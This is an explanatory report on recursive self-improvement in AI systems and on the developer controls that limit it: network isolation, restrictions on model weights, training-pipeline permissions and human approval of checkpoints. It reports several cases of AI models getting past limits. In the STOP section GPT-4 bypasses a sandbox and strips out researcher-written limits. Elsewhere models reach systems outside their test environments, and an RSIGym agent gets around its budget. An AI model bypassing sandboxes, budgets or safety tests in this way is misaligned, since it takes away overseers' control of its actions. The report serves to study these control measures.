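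The restriction does slow the process, because every round has to wait for people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how much depends on the time each round takes. Let $A_n$ be the system's ability after $n$ rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on present ability:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n).$$

If every round takes at least time $T_{\min}$, at most $t/T_{\min}$ rounds can finish by time $t$. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability remains finite at any time $t$. This rules out the runaway case in the earlier equation, where $p$ is above 1.

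It still does not rule out very fast growth. With $f(A) = A^2$ and a starting ability of 2, ability rises to 6, 42 and then 1,806 over three rounds. If people take a month over each round, the oracle gets only 12 rounds a year, but that doesn't limit how much it gains in each. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, the gains per round will be far smaller than in this example, whether or not people are involved.

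An oracle may also need people to run fewer experiments than the earlier figures suggest, because a model can learn to predict some of the results. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, to propose better changes to language models. A typical training setup would have required scores for 25,600 proposals, and testing them all at about 45 chip-hours each would have cost more than $16 million. Instead, the researchers ran only 200 experiments and used GPT-6 Sol to predict most of the scores from records of past experiments. The trained model's proposals produced larger average gains than GPT-6 Sol's own. A human team could run 200 experiments for an oracle without much difficulty.

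However, the predictor needed a steady supply of new results. In a version that received none after the start, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72 percent to 37 percent, which is worse than chance. It wrongly predicted that one change to the training algorithm would help one family of models. As training rewarded that mistake, the share of proposals for the family that included the change rose from 30 to 79 percent. In the version that received new results, the researchers tested the change, found that it did harm and added the result to the predictor's records, after which the share fell to 8 percent.

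Withholding code execution slows self-improvement less as models improve, because better models need people to run fewer experiments for them. If half of a model's ideas are bad and it cannot tell which, people have to run a great many experiments. They would have far fewer to run for a model with good research taste.

### Cutting the network

A developer can let a system run code and still cut it off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. Tests of a model's hacking skills should also run offline by default, except for one connection to the interface through which the model receives and answers requests. The system needs that connection because the model usually runs on other machines.

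As long as network isolation holds, an agent cannot copy its weights to outside machines. It also cannot collect new training examples from the web, use another company's model as a teacher or judge, or order a training run from a rented platform. An agent might otherwise use these outside resources as substitutes when a developer closes its own training pipeline.

Blocking internet access limits the other routes more on a hobbyist's laptop than inside an AI company. An agent on the laptop gets almost everything it needs to train a strong model from elsewhere, so without a network it can do little more than edit its harness and run tiny experiments. Inside an AI company, the training data, weights, code and chips may all be on the same internal network. Si and colleagues gave their search a starting program, a fixed set of data, a way to score results and a cluster of chips. They used outside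 models and cloud storage, but a company with its own models could run the same loop without an internet connection.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is an environment for testing research agents. In one run, an agent without public network access still built its own tasks and trained nine checkpoints. Its final model scored below the original, as did the model from a similar run with network access. An offline agent can also rewrite its harness without changing the model's weights.

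Without network access, a company's agents still could not look up a method that a rival published that morning or gather examples of a skill missing from the company's data. People could bring in approved papers and datasets, though, so the agents would get this material later. Isolation can also fail. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation.

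### What the limits cost

Permission to run code is hard to withdraw because it also makes an agent useful. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while such work would normally take two to three days. A text-only model could have suggested the same settings, but the engineer would have had to try each one.

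Finding a fault this way takes a series of small experiments, much like searching for a better training method, so a developer can't easily allow code execution for debugging and forbid it for research. The developer can limit which programs, data and hardware the code may use, but an agent that repairs training jobs needs access to those jobs.

Network limits are much less disruptive. Anthropic blocks outbound traffic from its clusters by default and still does its research on them. Some work needs the internet, including certain security evaluations, and strong isolation takes effort to build and maintain. During a wider campaign to harden its systems in 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort was substantial, but the company had reason to make much of it anyway, to prevent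 theft of its model weights and to protect other people's computers from its models.

Cutting off agents' network access is therefore worthwhile, even though it leaves an AI company's internal self-improvement loop largely intact. Removing code execution would slow that loop far more, but it would make the company's agents much less valuable, and the company might fall behind competitors that still allowed code execution. A company unwilling to remove it can still restrict what the code can access, starting with the model's weights.

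## Limits on access to model weights

A model usually runs on different machines from those where its agents write and execute code, so a developer can give an agent a lot of freedom and still keep the weights out of its reach. "Access to the weights" can mean running a model, copying its weights, editing them, or ordering a changed checkpoint from a training service. How much a limit on access prevents depends on which of these operations it covers.

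### Four operations on weights

Someone who runs a model sends it a prompt and receives an answer without ever handling the weights. This is enough to rewrite a harness, as it is with a closed model behind an API.

Copying a model's weights means reading the files that hold them and writing them somewhere else. Anyone with a copy can run, edit and train it without the developer's permission.

Editing means changing the weights directly. In *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images edits its own weights. The model first writes an addition to its harness, such as a procedure to follow, and keeps it if it raises scores on new questions. It then works through questions with and without the addition, while a program records how the addition changes the activity in each layer of the network. The program rewrites a few neurons per layer to produce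 much the same change without the addition, and leaves the other weights unchanged. In tests, the edited model without the addition did better than the original model with it. This kind of editing requires access to read the activity inside the network and to change its weights.

An agent can order a changed checkpoint from a fine-tuning service without holding the weights. The agent submits examples, or a way to score answers, and the service trains the model and returns the name of a new checkpoint. The agent can run this checkpoint like any other model, while the weights stay on the service's machines. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) pointed out early on that companies were starting to offer fine-tuning of closed models through an API, and that a self-improvement loop could plausibly include it.

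| Operation | What the agent handles | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Prompts and answers | Harness edits, research advice, writing training data |
| Copying | The weights files | All four operations, outside the developer's control |
| Editing | Individual weights and the activity inside the network | Direct changes to the model |
| Ordering training | Examples, scores and the name of a checkpoint | A changed model whose weights the agent never sees |

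An experiment in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) illustrates that a model can help change its own weights by producing only text. A four-billion-parameter model proposed programs, and an interpreter (software that executes code) ran them to get the correct outputs. A filter kept the programs whose outputs the model got wrong, and the researchers retrained the model on those. Its accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled.

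That gain did not clearly compound. Data from the third generation produced a model only 2.1 points better than the one trained on data that the original model had proposed and selected, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that a model can obtain better weights without direct access to them, but not that the improved model is then better at producing training data.

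An agent that can't access its own weights may still be free to work on another model's. With enough hardware, it could download an open model and fine-tune it, or train one from scratch, as Conitzer's AI did. It can also pass on some of its skill by producing text for another model to train on. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier projects that trained small models on records of GPT-4 at work, without needing GPT-4's weights. An AI company's next model is also a separate set of weights, so restricting access to the current model's weights does not stop that model from helping to train its successor.

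### The frozen-weight ceiling

If a developer prevents an agent from copying, editing or training its model, so that it can only run the model, the agent can still rewrite its harness (also called a scaffold). *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) concludes that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling on how much the agent can improve this way, but don't guarantee that it will approach that ceiling smoothly.

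Their argument starts with an agent that keeps revising a piece of code. Let $V$ be the quality of the code on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of tests it passes. Let $z_0$ be the first draft and $\eta_t$ the gain in round $t$. Quality cannot exceed 1, so however many rounds there are,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0).$$

Positive gains with a finite total must shrink towards zero. If the agent can't produce anything better than some limit $B < 1$ with its present tools, the same holds with $B$ in place of 1. As long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed, so does $B$, and the loop has diminishing returns.

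Rewriting the harness may enlarge that set. In an example from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a flaky test, one that fails at random, delays an agent. The agent writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check patches it couldn't check before, so $B$ rises while the weights stay the same. The weights $W$ still set a final ceiling, $V^*(W)$, which only new weights or a new architecture can raise.

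Suppose an agent's first draft scores 0.40, its tools limit the score to 0.60, and each round of revision closes half the remaining gap. The first three rounds gain 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, bringing the score to 0.575, and the loop appears nearly finished. Then the agent writes a tool that raises the limit to 0.80. The next round gains 0.1125, more than any previous round, and an auditor who checked only whether the weights had changed would have had no warning. But if the weights limit the score to 0.90, better tools can never raise it more than 0.50 above the first draft's score.

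The conclusion depends on two assumptions, neither of which anyone has measured:

- rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach, with no change to the weights;
- for any given weights, there is a highest quality that no harness the model can build will exceed.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra in the proof-checking language Lean, but this check can't establish whether real agents satisfy the assumptions. They also designed an experiment to test the argument but did not run it. It would use the same model with four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that adds code search, and one that also lets the model write new tools and keep them. Each version would get the same tasks and the same number of rounds. If the first assumption is right, the model should solve tasks with richer harnesses that it fails with simpler ones even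 after many attempts, and only an agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise its plateau partway through a run.

The data they did collect fit the theory without confirming it. When Claude Sonnet revised its own fixes for 55 real software bugs, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over successive rounds. But the agent stopped as soon as it solved a task, so the later averages contain more zeros and only the harder tasks could still improve. In 401 real programming sessions with AI help, the amount of code changed also tapered off from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. The same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so the pattern may reflect how people and machines edit code.

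Running more agents doesn't raise the ceiling in this model. Picking the best of several answers only reaches the best single agent's ceiling sooner. A majority vote could exceed that ceiling if the agents failed on different tasks, but in a test of 30 agents from one model family, the majority failed on 23 of the 55 bugs.

The argument has limited relevance to recursive self-improvement, because a score capped at 1 must level off whatever the agent does. Research ability has no obvious maximum score, and when models reach the top score on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an open-ended objective would violate the assumption of a fixed maximum, and offer only informal reasons to expect a plateau in that case.

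The ceiling also holds only while the harness cannot bring in new weights. SEAL trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data, and a harness that can get such data into a training run raises $V^*(W)$ itself. By the same reasoning, a harness that can call a stronger model is no longer subject to the first model's ceiling. Freezing the weights therefore caps improvement through the harness only if the developer also blocks the harness's access to training services and other models. SEAL had a separate limit, which was that performance on earlier tasks declined as updates accumulated.

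If the first assumption is right, an agent that rewrote its harness between an AI company's safety tests could become considerably more capable without triggering a new test. The companies already test models with good harnesses, but they mostly schedule new tests around training. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind reassesses a model after a post-training run. Anthropic does so after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering self-rewritten harnesses, because it applies to any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including systems that only its own staff use.

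### What agents have achieved with fixed weights

STOP was an early test of a language model improving its own harness, a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, asks the model for better versions, and returns the best one. Zelikman and colleagues ran the improver on its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, average results on a difficult pattern-finding problem rose over the first three rounds. An improver from a four-round run also beat the original on five other problems. On a set of logic puzzles, the original's solutions scored 21 percent and the new improver's scored 75 percent.

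The same procedure lowered average performance with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only 12 percent of runs produced an improvement of at least 3 percent. The decline was more gradual with the open-weight model Mixtral.

STOP also gives a reason to keep restrictions outside the harness. The improver had a setting that made it test code in a sandbox. In 10,000 attempts to write a better improver, GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox 0.42 percent of the time, typically adding a comment about efficiency. When GPT-4 simplified the improver's code, it often removed limits that Zelikman and colleagues had written there.

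*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves its own code. The agent ran for 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fixed weights, and its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. It gave itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

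This result provides some evidence of recursion. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to later agents didn't help with the next change, and gains soon tapered off. The improved agents were apparently better at improving agents, even though they all used the same weights. A successor system, *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets the agent edit the procedure it uses to generate later modifications.

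The benefit of the final harness depended on the model inside it. The harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent, but OpenAI's o3-mini improved only from 23 to 33 percent. This is what one would expect if the weights set a ceiling on performance, but neither these scores nor the run itself, which took about two weeks for 80 rounds, shows that either model had reached one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have brought further gains.

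By 2026, automated searches could find harnesses that beat those engineers had built by hand. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a search using Anthropic's Claude Code found a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 that outperformed a hand-built one on TerminalBench-2, a test of command-line work. In *Self-Harness* (2026), models proposed small edits to their own harnesses, and scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *Self-Harness* distinguishes such bounded edits under fixed benchmarks from open-ended self-improvement.

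An agent can improve even if the developer locks both the weights and the harness's program code. In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model could change only its instructions, its memory and a library of skills, which are mostly written procedures. On unseen tasks from a benchmark of law-firm knowledge, the share completed in full rose from 30 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35 to 46 percent for Qwen3.8-Flash. Gains like these can build up because, as Chen and colleagues observe, changes to the harness remain after the task ends, while a revised answer is lost.

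A model's ability also affects how much freedom it can use. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) asked three models to improve the written instructions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each model did this both by following a fixed pipeline called SkillOpt and by designing its own process within the same data and budget limits. Qwen3.5-4B initially scored 30.7 percent in mathematics and 66.9 percent on search questions.

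| Model making the improvements | Mathematics, own process | Mathematics, fixed pipeline | Search, own process | Search, fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.7% | No valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better with its own process, while the medium model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better with the pipeline. When Qwen3.5-27B designed its own process, the final scores were still higher than the starting ones, but the gain was smaller than with the pipeline.

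Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite this result as fitting their theory's prediction that harness changes help only as far as the frozen model allows. The support is weaker than it looks, because the model being improved was the same in every row and so had the same ceiling. With GPT-5.5 as the research agent, it reached 65.3 percent in mathematics, so the ceiling was at least that high. With the medium model, it stopped at 49.2 percent because the medium model was worse at finding improvements. A search can therefore stall well below the limit that the weights impose, and a stronger research agent can then restart progress.

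Tian and colleagues directly compared harness edits with training on travel-planning tasks with strict requirements. A separate model, Kimi K3, proposed edits to the harness of Qwen3.5-4B. The score on unseen tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.30, largely because the agent got stuck in loops less often and delivered a plan in 90 percent of runs, up from 55 percent. The share of runs that ended in a poor plan did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 82 records of its own successful runs, which raised its score with the improved harness to 0.38. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning cut poor plans from about a quarter of runs to one in twenty.

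That looks like a limit that only new weights could raise, but it may partly be another stalled search, since the reports Kimi K3 worked from didn't show what made the plans poor.

Freezing the weights also makes the harness route less productive. *CHART* (2026) ran the same harness search on a model at three levels of training, and the search found better harnesses for the more-trained versions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* points out that additions to a harness take up space in the prompt every time the model runs, and that training the gain into the weights frees that space. An agent with frozen weights can't free the space this way. The restriction thus slows the harness route and probably limits how far it can go, but nobody knows where that limit is.

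### Protecting weights from theft

Weight security protects against copying of the model's weights by outsiders, employees or the model itself. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune away the model's safeguards, run as many copies as their hardware allowed, and use them for AI research without monitoring by the developer. The developer could not take the model back. As long as it prevents copying, good security therefore limits how many groups can run a self-improvement loop with the most capable models.

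Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabyte per second, sending the whole file takes about eleven and a half days. A thief could compress the file or find another way out, but the limit gives the developer time to notice the theft.

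Limits on access to model weights don't slow the developer's own research, because its staff and agents have permission to run the model and training jobs change the weights inside the protected network. The limits also don't stop customers from improving a harness, as Zelikman and colleagues did without access to GPT-4's weights.

### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then perform all four operations on those models, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. The effect of withholding other models' weights therefore depends on how much less capable the published models are.

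*AutoLab* (2026) gives one measure of that gap. It tests models on long research and engineering tasks, including developing models and speeding up code for AI chips. In June 2026, the best open-weight model it tested, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.46, close to second-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50 but far behind the leading closed model. Open-weight models were particularly weak at optimizing code for Nvidia's chips, a skill that would make training cheaper.

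Keeping weights private delays outsiders until another developer publishes a comparably capable model. The delay is longer for models that companies use internally before releasing them. Even with an open model, outsiders would need a lot of computing power to turn it into a much better one. A company's own models can keep improving even if their weights are private, as long as its agents can order or influence training.

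## Limits on access to the training pipeline

Training a new model takes several steps, and a developer can let an agent do some of them but not others. For instance, the agent might be allowed to write training examples but not to start the training run or deploy the finished model. The remaining routes to recursive self-improvement depend on which steps the developer withholds.

### Five permissions

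An agent with permission to supply training data can choose or write the examples a model learns from. Without that permission, it can't fine-tune a model on material it has picked, though it might still improve the training run in other ways.

Training settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of examples moves the weights, and the number of training steps. Training code covers everything else about how a model learns, including its architecture and its loss function, the formula that measures its errors. An agent that can't change the settings or the code can't try a new training method on the company's models. It could still develop one on a tiny model in a sandbox and give the code to an engineer, so this restriction slows the search for new methods but doesn't block it.

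Graders define what counts as a good answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use graders to compare finished checkpoints. An agent that cannot write graders for either purpose has to work towards a target that someone else set. This rules out open-ended self-improvement, in which the system changes what counts as better, but the agent can still get as close to the target as its ability allows.

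Withholding graders may even make recursive self-improvement work better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent searches for solutions to a task and sees one score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner one, and the system uses a separate score to choose which rewrites to keep. If both loops used the same score, an agent that had merely learned to inflate it would look like an improvement. A developer who wanted the fastest self-improvement would therefore have good reason to deny the agent access to the second score.

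If only people can launch training jobs, the agent has to wait for an engineer to start each job it plans. The wait hardly matters for a job that takes a week, but it greatly slows a search made up of hundreds of short jobs.

Someone also has to approve a checkpoint before it replaces the model that people and agents are using. An agent that can't give this approval can keep training checkpoints, but none of them can take over the research. Recursive self-improvement requires that step, so a developer can interrupt it by withholding approval, even if agents do everything else.

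| Permission | What an agent can't do without it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Fine-tune on examples it chose | Adjust settings, code and rewards |
| Changing settings or code | Test new training methods in the pipeline | Improve the data, or develop methods on small models elsewhere |
| Writing rewards or graders | Change what counts as better | Improve towards the existing target |
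| Launching jobs | Search without waiting for people | Write complete plans for people to launch |
| Approving checkpoints | Put its own successor to work | Train and compare any number of candidates |

### How RSIGym divides access

RSIGym, released in October 2026, turns several of these permissions into switches, so researchers can give the same agent more or less access and compare the results. The research agent works in a small container without AI chips, which holds its harness code, data and notes. For everything else it calls five services that Meng and colleagues set up:

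- a training service, which takes data, settings and optionally a new loss function, fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a rented platform, and returns the name of a checkpoint;
- an inference service, which runs the original model and any new checkpoints;
- a rollout service, through which the agent can ask a stronger model to write training data or judge answers;
- an evaluation service, which tests a model together with a harness and returns scores and full logs;
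- a sandbox service for other computing, such as checking generated data.

Each run has its own key, and a service checks the key's permissions and remaining budget before doing anything. Researchers can switch off a whole service or fix particular settings within it. If the training and rollout services are off, the agent can improve only the harness, and the frozen weights limit how much it can gain. If training is on but every setting is fixed, the agent can improve the model only through the data it supplies. In the joint version, it can change the data, the settings and the harness.

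The agent never controls the official grader. It can run trial evaluations during the run, but at the end it submits one checkpoint and one harness, and the platform scores the pair under rules fixed in advance. The agent has $500 per run to spend on the services, and when the money runs out, any training job in progress stops.

The score, called the RSI-Index, is the mean share of the remaining gap that the agent closed. On each benchmark, let $x$ be the starting system's score and $y$ the submitted system's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the average, over all the benchmarks, of

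$$\frac{y - x}{1 - x}.$$

Claude Opus 5, for example, raised the starting system's score on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the software-bug test, from 17.67 to 50.33 percent. The starting system was 82.33 points short of a perfect score, so the gain of 32.66 points closed about 40 percent of the gap. This share is negative if the system gets worse.

### What agents did with each permission

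Six research agents each made one joint run on each of five benchmarks: software bugs, command-line work, competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, and a set of science, office and finance tasks. They all started from a minimal harness and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a fairly small open model that had not yet been fine-tuned into a useful assistant.

Scores rose in 29 of the 30 runs. Opus 5 had the highest index, 0.4809, and GPT-6 Sol had the lowest, 0.2079. Mathematics raised Opus 5's index a lot. Opus 5 closed 97 percent of the gap there, compared with 18 percent on the command-line test, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without mathematics, its mean over the remaining four benchmarks was 0.36.

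Meng and colleagues then had Opus 5 repeat two of the benchmarks with fewer permissions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

| What Opus 5 could change | Model it worked on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, settings and harness | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | +32.7 | +16.5 |
| Data only | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| Data only, no public network | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Not run | −2.6 |
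| Harness only | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct | +16.7 | +12.0 |

With access only to the data, Opus 5 produced a model that succeeded 6 more times in 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 fewer times in 267 on Terminal-Bench. Both differences could be chance, since scores can easily move by one or two percentage points between identical evaluations. The gains with access only to the harness, 16.7 and 12.0 percentage points, are much too large to be chance.

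The run without public network access ended at 0.0787, against 0.1049 for the starting system. Opus 5 traced the trouble to its own data, where it had merged the stronger model's reasoning into the text of the answers. Checkpoints trained on this data learned not to reason at all. After fixing the format, the best Opus 5 could do was train on 690 records of the original model's own work, which leaves little room for the new model to improve on the original. The lack of network access was probably not the main problem, because the data-only run with a network did no better than chance either.

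The joint runs also suggest that much of the gain came from the harness. With the original weights, Opus 5's harness edits raised a trial score on Terminal-Bench from 6 to 10 out of 30. They fixed failures of execution, such as stopping when an output was cut short or repeating the same steps. A later, heavier round of training lowered the trial score from 11 to 9. The more heavily trained candidate did worse in eight of ten such comparisons. But training helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on SWE-bench, where training on 227 records of work raised the trial score from 0.344 to 0.600 with the same harness. Revoking the training service would probably have reduced the DeepSeek agent's gains on SWE-bench much more than Opus 5's gains on Terminal-Bench.

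In a further experiment, Opus 5 began with DeepSeek's existing harness instead of a minimal one and still raised the Terminal-Bench score from 0.3034 to 0.4082, mostly with its first rewrite. In another, doubling the budget to $1,000 in four repeat runs raised three scores, two of them by less than 0.03, and lowered the fourth.

The attempt closest to recursive self-improvement used Qwen3.8-27B as both the research agent and the target model. Fine-tuning on 472 examples appeared to raise the model's score on six trial tasks from 0.5816 to 0.7500. On all 37 tasks, however, the submitted system scored 0.5626, slightly below the original model's 0.5666. The agent had carried out every step of the research, but it chose which system to submit on too little evidence.

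These results have serious limits. Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The agents could read the test tasks during development, so the scores don't measure how well the gains carry over to new work. The harness-only runs used a different and more fully trained model, so the harness's share of the joint gain can't be calculated from the table. Meng and colleagues also stopped one run and excluded it because the agent was getting around its budget.

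Most importantly for recursion, no experiment tested whether an improved system does the next round of research better. Strong agents were improving a model too weak to replace them. The best submitted system solved 53 percent of the sampled SWE-bench problems, while Anthropic had reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

*RSI-Opt* (2026) goes somewhat further. One agent improves the procedures and tools that a second agent uses to improve optimizers, the part of the training code that updates a model's weights. Later generations inherit and revise those procedures. But the underlying language model's weights, the scoring rule and the first agent's instructions stay fixed, so the process never improves the first agent.

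### When a few settings come with the data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, July 2026), which shares several researchers with RSIGym, suggests that an agent with permission to supply data can do more than RSIGym's data-only result might imply. Four agents supplied training examples and could also change settings on an approved list, while the training code, the graders and everything else stayed fixed. Each had 16 hours and $500 to improve the base model that RSIGym later used.

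Some gains were large. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 12 to 46 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score on competition mathematics from 30 to 53 percent and on Terminal-Bench from 1 to 20 percent. Of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, 20 scored above the untrained model. The other 4 scored below it, all on science questions or on software bugs in a range of programming languages.

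The approved settings may explain some of the difference from RSIGym. An agent that sees training making the model worse can lower the learning rate or stop earlier, and RSIGym's joint runs suggest that this matters. An agent with a fixed recipe has to find data that suits it. But the two experiments also used different agents and harnesses, and each result comes from one run. The safest reading is that permission to supply data can help an agent a great deal on some tasks, and that a developer who wants to withhold it in practice should also pay attention to the settings.

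The agents did not improve steadily, even with access to feedback. In 14 of the 24 combinations, a later attempt beat the first. But of the 23 searches that continued past their best attempt, 18 ended on a worse attempt and 5 ended on one that matched it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15 percent on eight mathematics attempts before jumping to 55 percent.

Meng and colleagues also let Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, modify its own weights. Over several attempts, it repaired mistakes in its training data and raised its score on a hard software test from 8 to 21 percent, but never matched the 33 percent it had scored before this training. Its best attempt, at 22 percent, was meant to check whether training itself was lowering the score. That attempt used a single example and a negligible learning rate, which should have left the model almost unchanged, so part of the drop may come from chance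 or from the way the test ran.

### Influence without access

A developer could withhold all five permissions and still let a model shape its successor. People may train the successor on text the model wrote, use the model to score answers, or ask it why a training run is failing.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method for training a model on text it writes itself. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The lists that led to the best answers become training examples for the original model, which gradually learns to write better lists.

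The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On its own, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly, and training it on the passage barely improved that score.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own lists, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own lists, after SEAL | 47.0% |

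After two rounds, the small model wrote training material that worked slightly better for it than GPT-4.1's. In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model chose from a list of ways to vary the examples and set up the training. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before SEAL. A configuration designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved that way.

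SEAL is a small case of real recursion, because training made the model better at producing its own training data. The gains levelled off quickly. Testing a list took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 250 lists in each round one after another would take two to three hours. Every passage also needed questions with known answers, which came from an existing dataset. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in front of it. This would remove the need for the dataset, but it would also make the model responsible for part of the grading.

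SEAL gave its model narrow permissions. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a model could in principle write arbitrary code to change itself, but SEAL lets it produce only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Withholding the training code and the grader would not have stopped this loop, because the model never had either. Even if a model has no permission to add training data, staff at a company can run much the same loop by hand by asking it for thousands of worked solutions and adding the good ones to the next training set.

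Models also grade outputs during training. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was trained partly with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does some of the judging that people would otherwise do. The judging model needs no access to the weights, the code or the jobs, yet its grades help determine which behaviour training strengthens. Zweiger and colleagues argue that when a model supplies its own rewards, its current ability to evaluate answers limits how far it can improve. They expect more improvement from learning on outside data. Their objection is a good one for a single model, but the limit would rise if each new model judged better than the last.

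The third kind of influence is help with the training run. A well-documented case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that early versions helped people train and deploy later ones. Researchers used the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout and propose fixes. It also built applications that let them compare its behaviour with earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt its harness and to find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's context.

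The model also analysed its own trial results. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work it was getting done per turn, the model devised simple text filters to count clarifying questions and pleased or displeased replies, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote a report. OpenAI called the overall acceleration powerful but put no number on it.

Much of this work needs only logs and code, which an engineer can paste into a prompt. Withholding pipeline access from GPT-5.3-Codex would have made its help slower and less convenient, but to prevent that help altogether, OpenAI would have had to stop its staff from asking for it.

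Going from proposing fixes to applying them is a small step, and some developers already let their models do both. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a workflow in which people plan an experiment and the model M2.7 then monitors the run, reads the logs, diagnoses odd measurements, debugs the code and adjusts the configuration. MiniMax says this makes up 30 to 50 percent of the daily work on its reinforcement learning experiments. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that the figure is an internal measurement and that the report gives too little detail for others to reproduce it.

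*AutoRL* (2026) describes a more explicit division of control between the researcher and AI agents. The researcher fixes the evaluation method, the budget and the permitted tools before a reinforcement learning run begins. During the run, four agents each monitor one aspect: the optimization, the model's attempts at tasks, the test scores or the efficiency. Other agents investigate problems and change the run while it continues. Although the agents can't change the evaluation method, they have wide freedom over how the model learns, which lets them do a large part of a research team's work.

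### Human approval of checkpoints

Since a model can influence its successor without formal access, the decision to start using the successor becomes more important. Human approval can interrupt recursive self-improvement only if it is required before a company first uses a checkpoint in its own research. A rule requiring approval only before customers get a model would not have interrupted research at OpenAI or Anthropic. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex were improving later versions before the public release, and Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before the company released it.

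It is at least practical for people to approve checkpoints, because a company adopts few new models, but they can't realistically approve every step. *Piccolo* (2026) describes how agents used about 600 experimental runs to develop a family of models that choose between given options. Reviewing each run for an hour would take one person 15 working weeks. Instead, people set priorities and reviewed major changes, and the agents made the other decisions.

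Many of those decisions were too small to send to a person. In one group of 341 questions, the error measure used in training kept falling, but the model got 13 fewer right than before. The agents responded by cutting that kind of example from 5.36 to 5.14 percent of the training data. In another case, they noticed that the model had become worse at arts questions and found that these made up only 3.1 percent of the training questions. They then compared adding knowledge questions alone with adding a balance of knowledge and arts questions. No single change like these would alarm a reviewer, but hundreds of them together produced the final models.

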